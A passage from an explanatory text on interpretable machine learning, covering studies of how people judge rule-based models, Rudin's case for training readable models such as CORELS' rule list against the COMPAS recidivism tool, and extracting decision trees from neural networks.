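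People don't clearly prefer short rules either. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim's crowdsourced study, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, found no strong preference for simple rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains. But people can find a rule plausible without understanding it, and a long rule might seem convincing because it gives more reasons.

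Kliegr's 2017 thesis, based on nearly 3,000 judgments, found that people tend to ignore how many cases support a rule. For example, they might trust a rule that is right in 5 cases out of 5 more than one that is right in 480 out of 500. This is a particular risk with large rule sets, such as those of Boutay and colleagues for CIFAR-10, where each rule covered six training images on average. The thesis also found limited evidence that people misread "and" in rules.

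In an experiment reported in *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), people read rules much faster when the layout lined up the same feature across all the rules. Showing conditions as graphics instead of symbols also helped, but less. Neither change reduced accuracy.

### Training an interpretable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for decisions that seriously affect people, one should train a model that people can read instead of explaining one they can't. An explanation that agrees with a network 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. If something goes wrong, someone must also examine two models instead of one.

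An explanation can also match a model's answers without describing how the model reaches them. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model could imitate COMPAS by using race even if COMPAS does not. Rudin would call such a model a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

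Rudin's alternative is a short list of rules that the program CORELS learned from data:

- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest
- otherwise, predict no arrest

Rudin reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of COMPAS forms contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms that record only the three facts the list uses. Rudin attributes the continued use of secret models partly to profit, since a company can't easily charge for three rules.

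The argument assumes that readable models can be accurate enough. Rudin's evidence comes mainly from structured data, where each input has a clear meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and readable models helped the team find errors in the data. Stan and colleagues write that more accurate models have often been less interpretable, but note that Rudin disputes this. Both views can be right for different kinds of data. The rules for CIFAR-10 matched the network's answer on only about half the test images, and nobody has readable rules that could replace a large language model.

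Rudin also claims that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, which would then be interpretable. But some exact translations are too large to read, such as a ReLU network's decision tree with 112 tests on a path. The claim is more convincing for short rules, because there would be little reason to keep a network if a short set of rules matched it exactly.

Extraction can even serve Rudin's aim. In Craven and Shavlik's tests, TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data. One could therefore train a network, extract a tree, test its accuracy and use it in place of the network.
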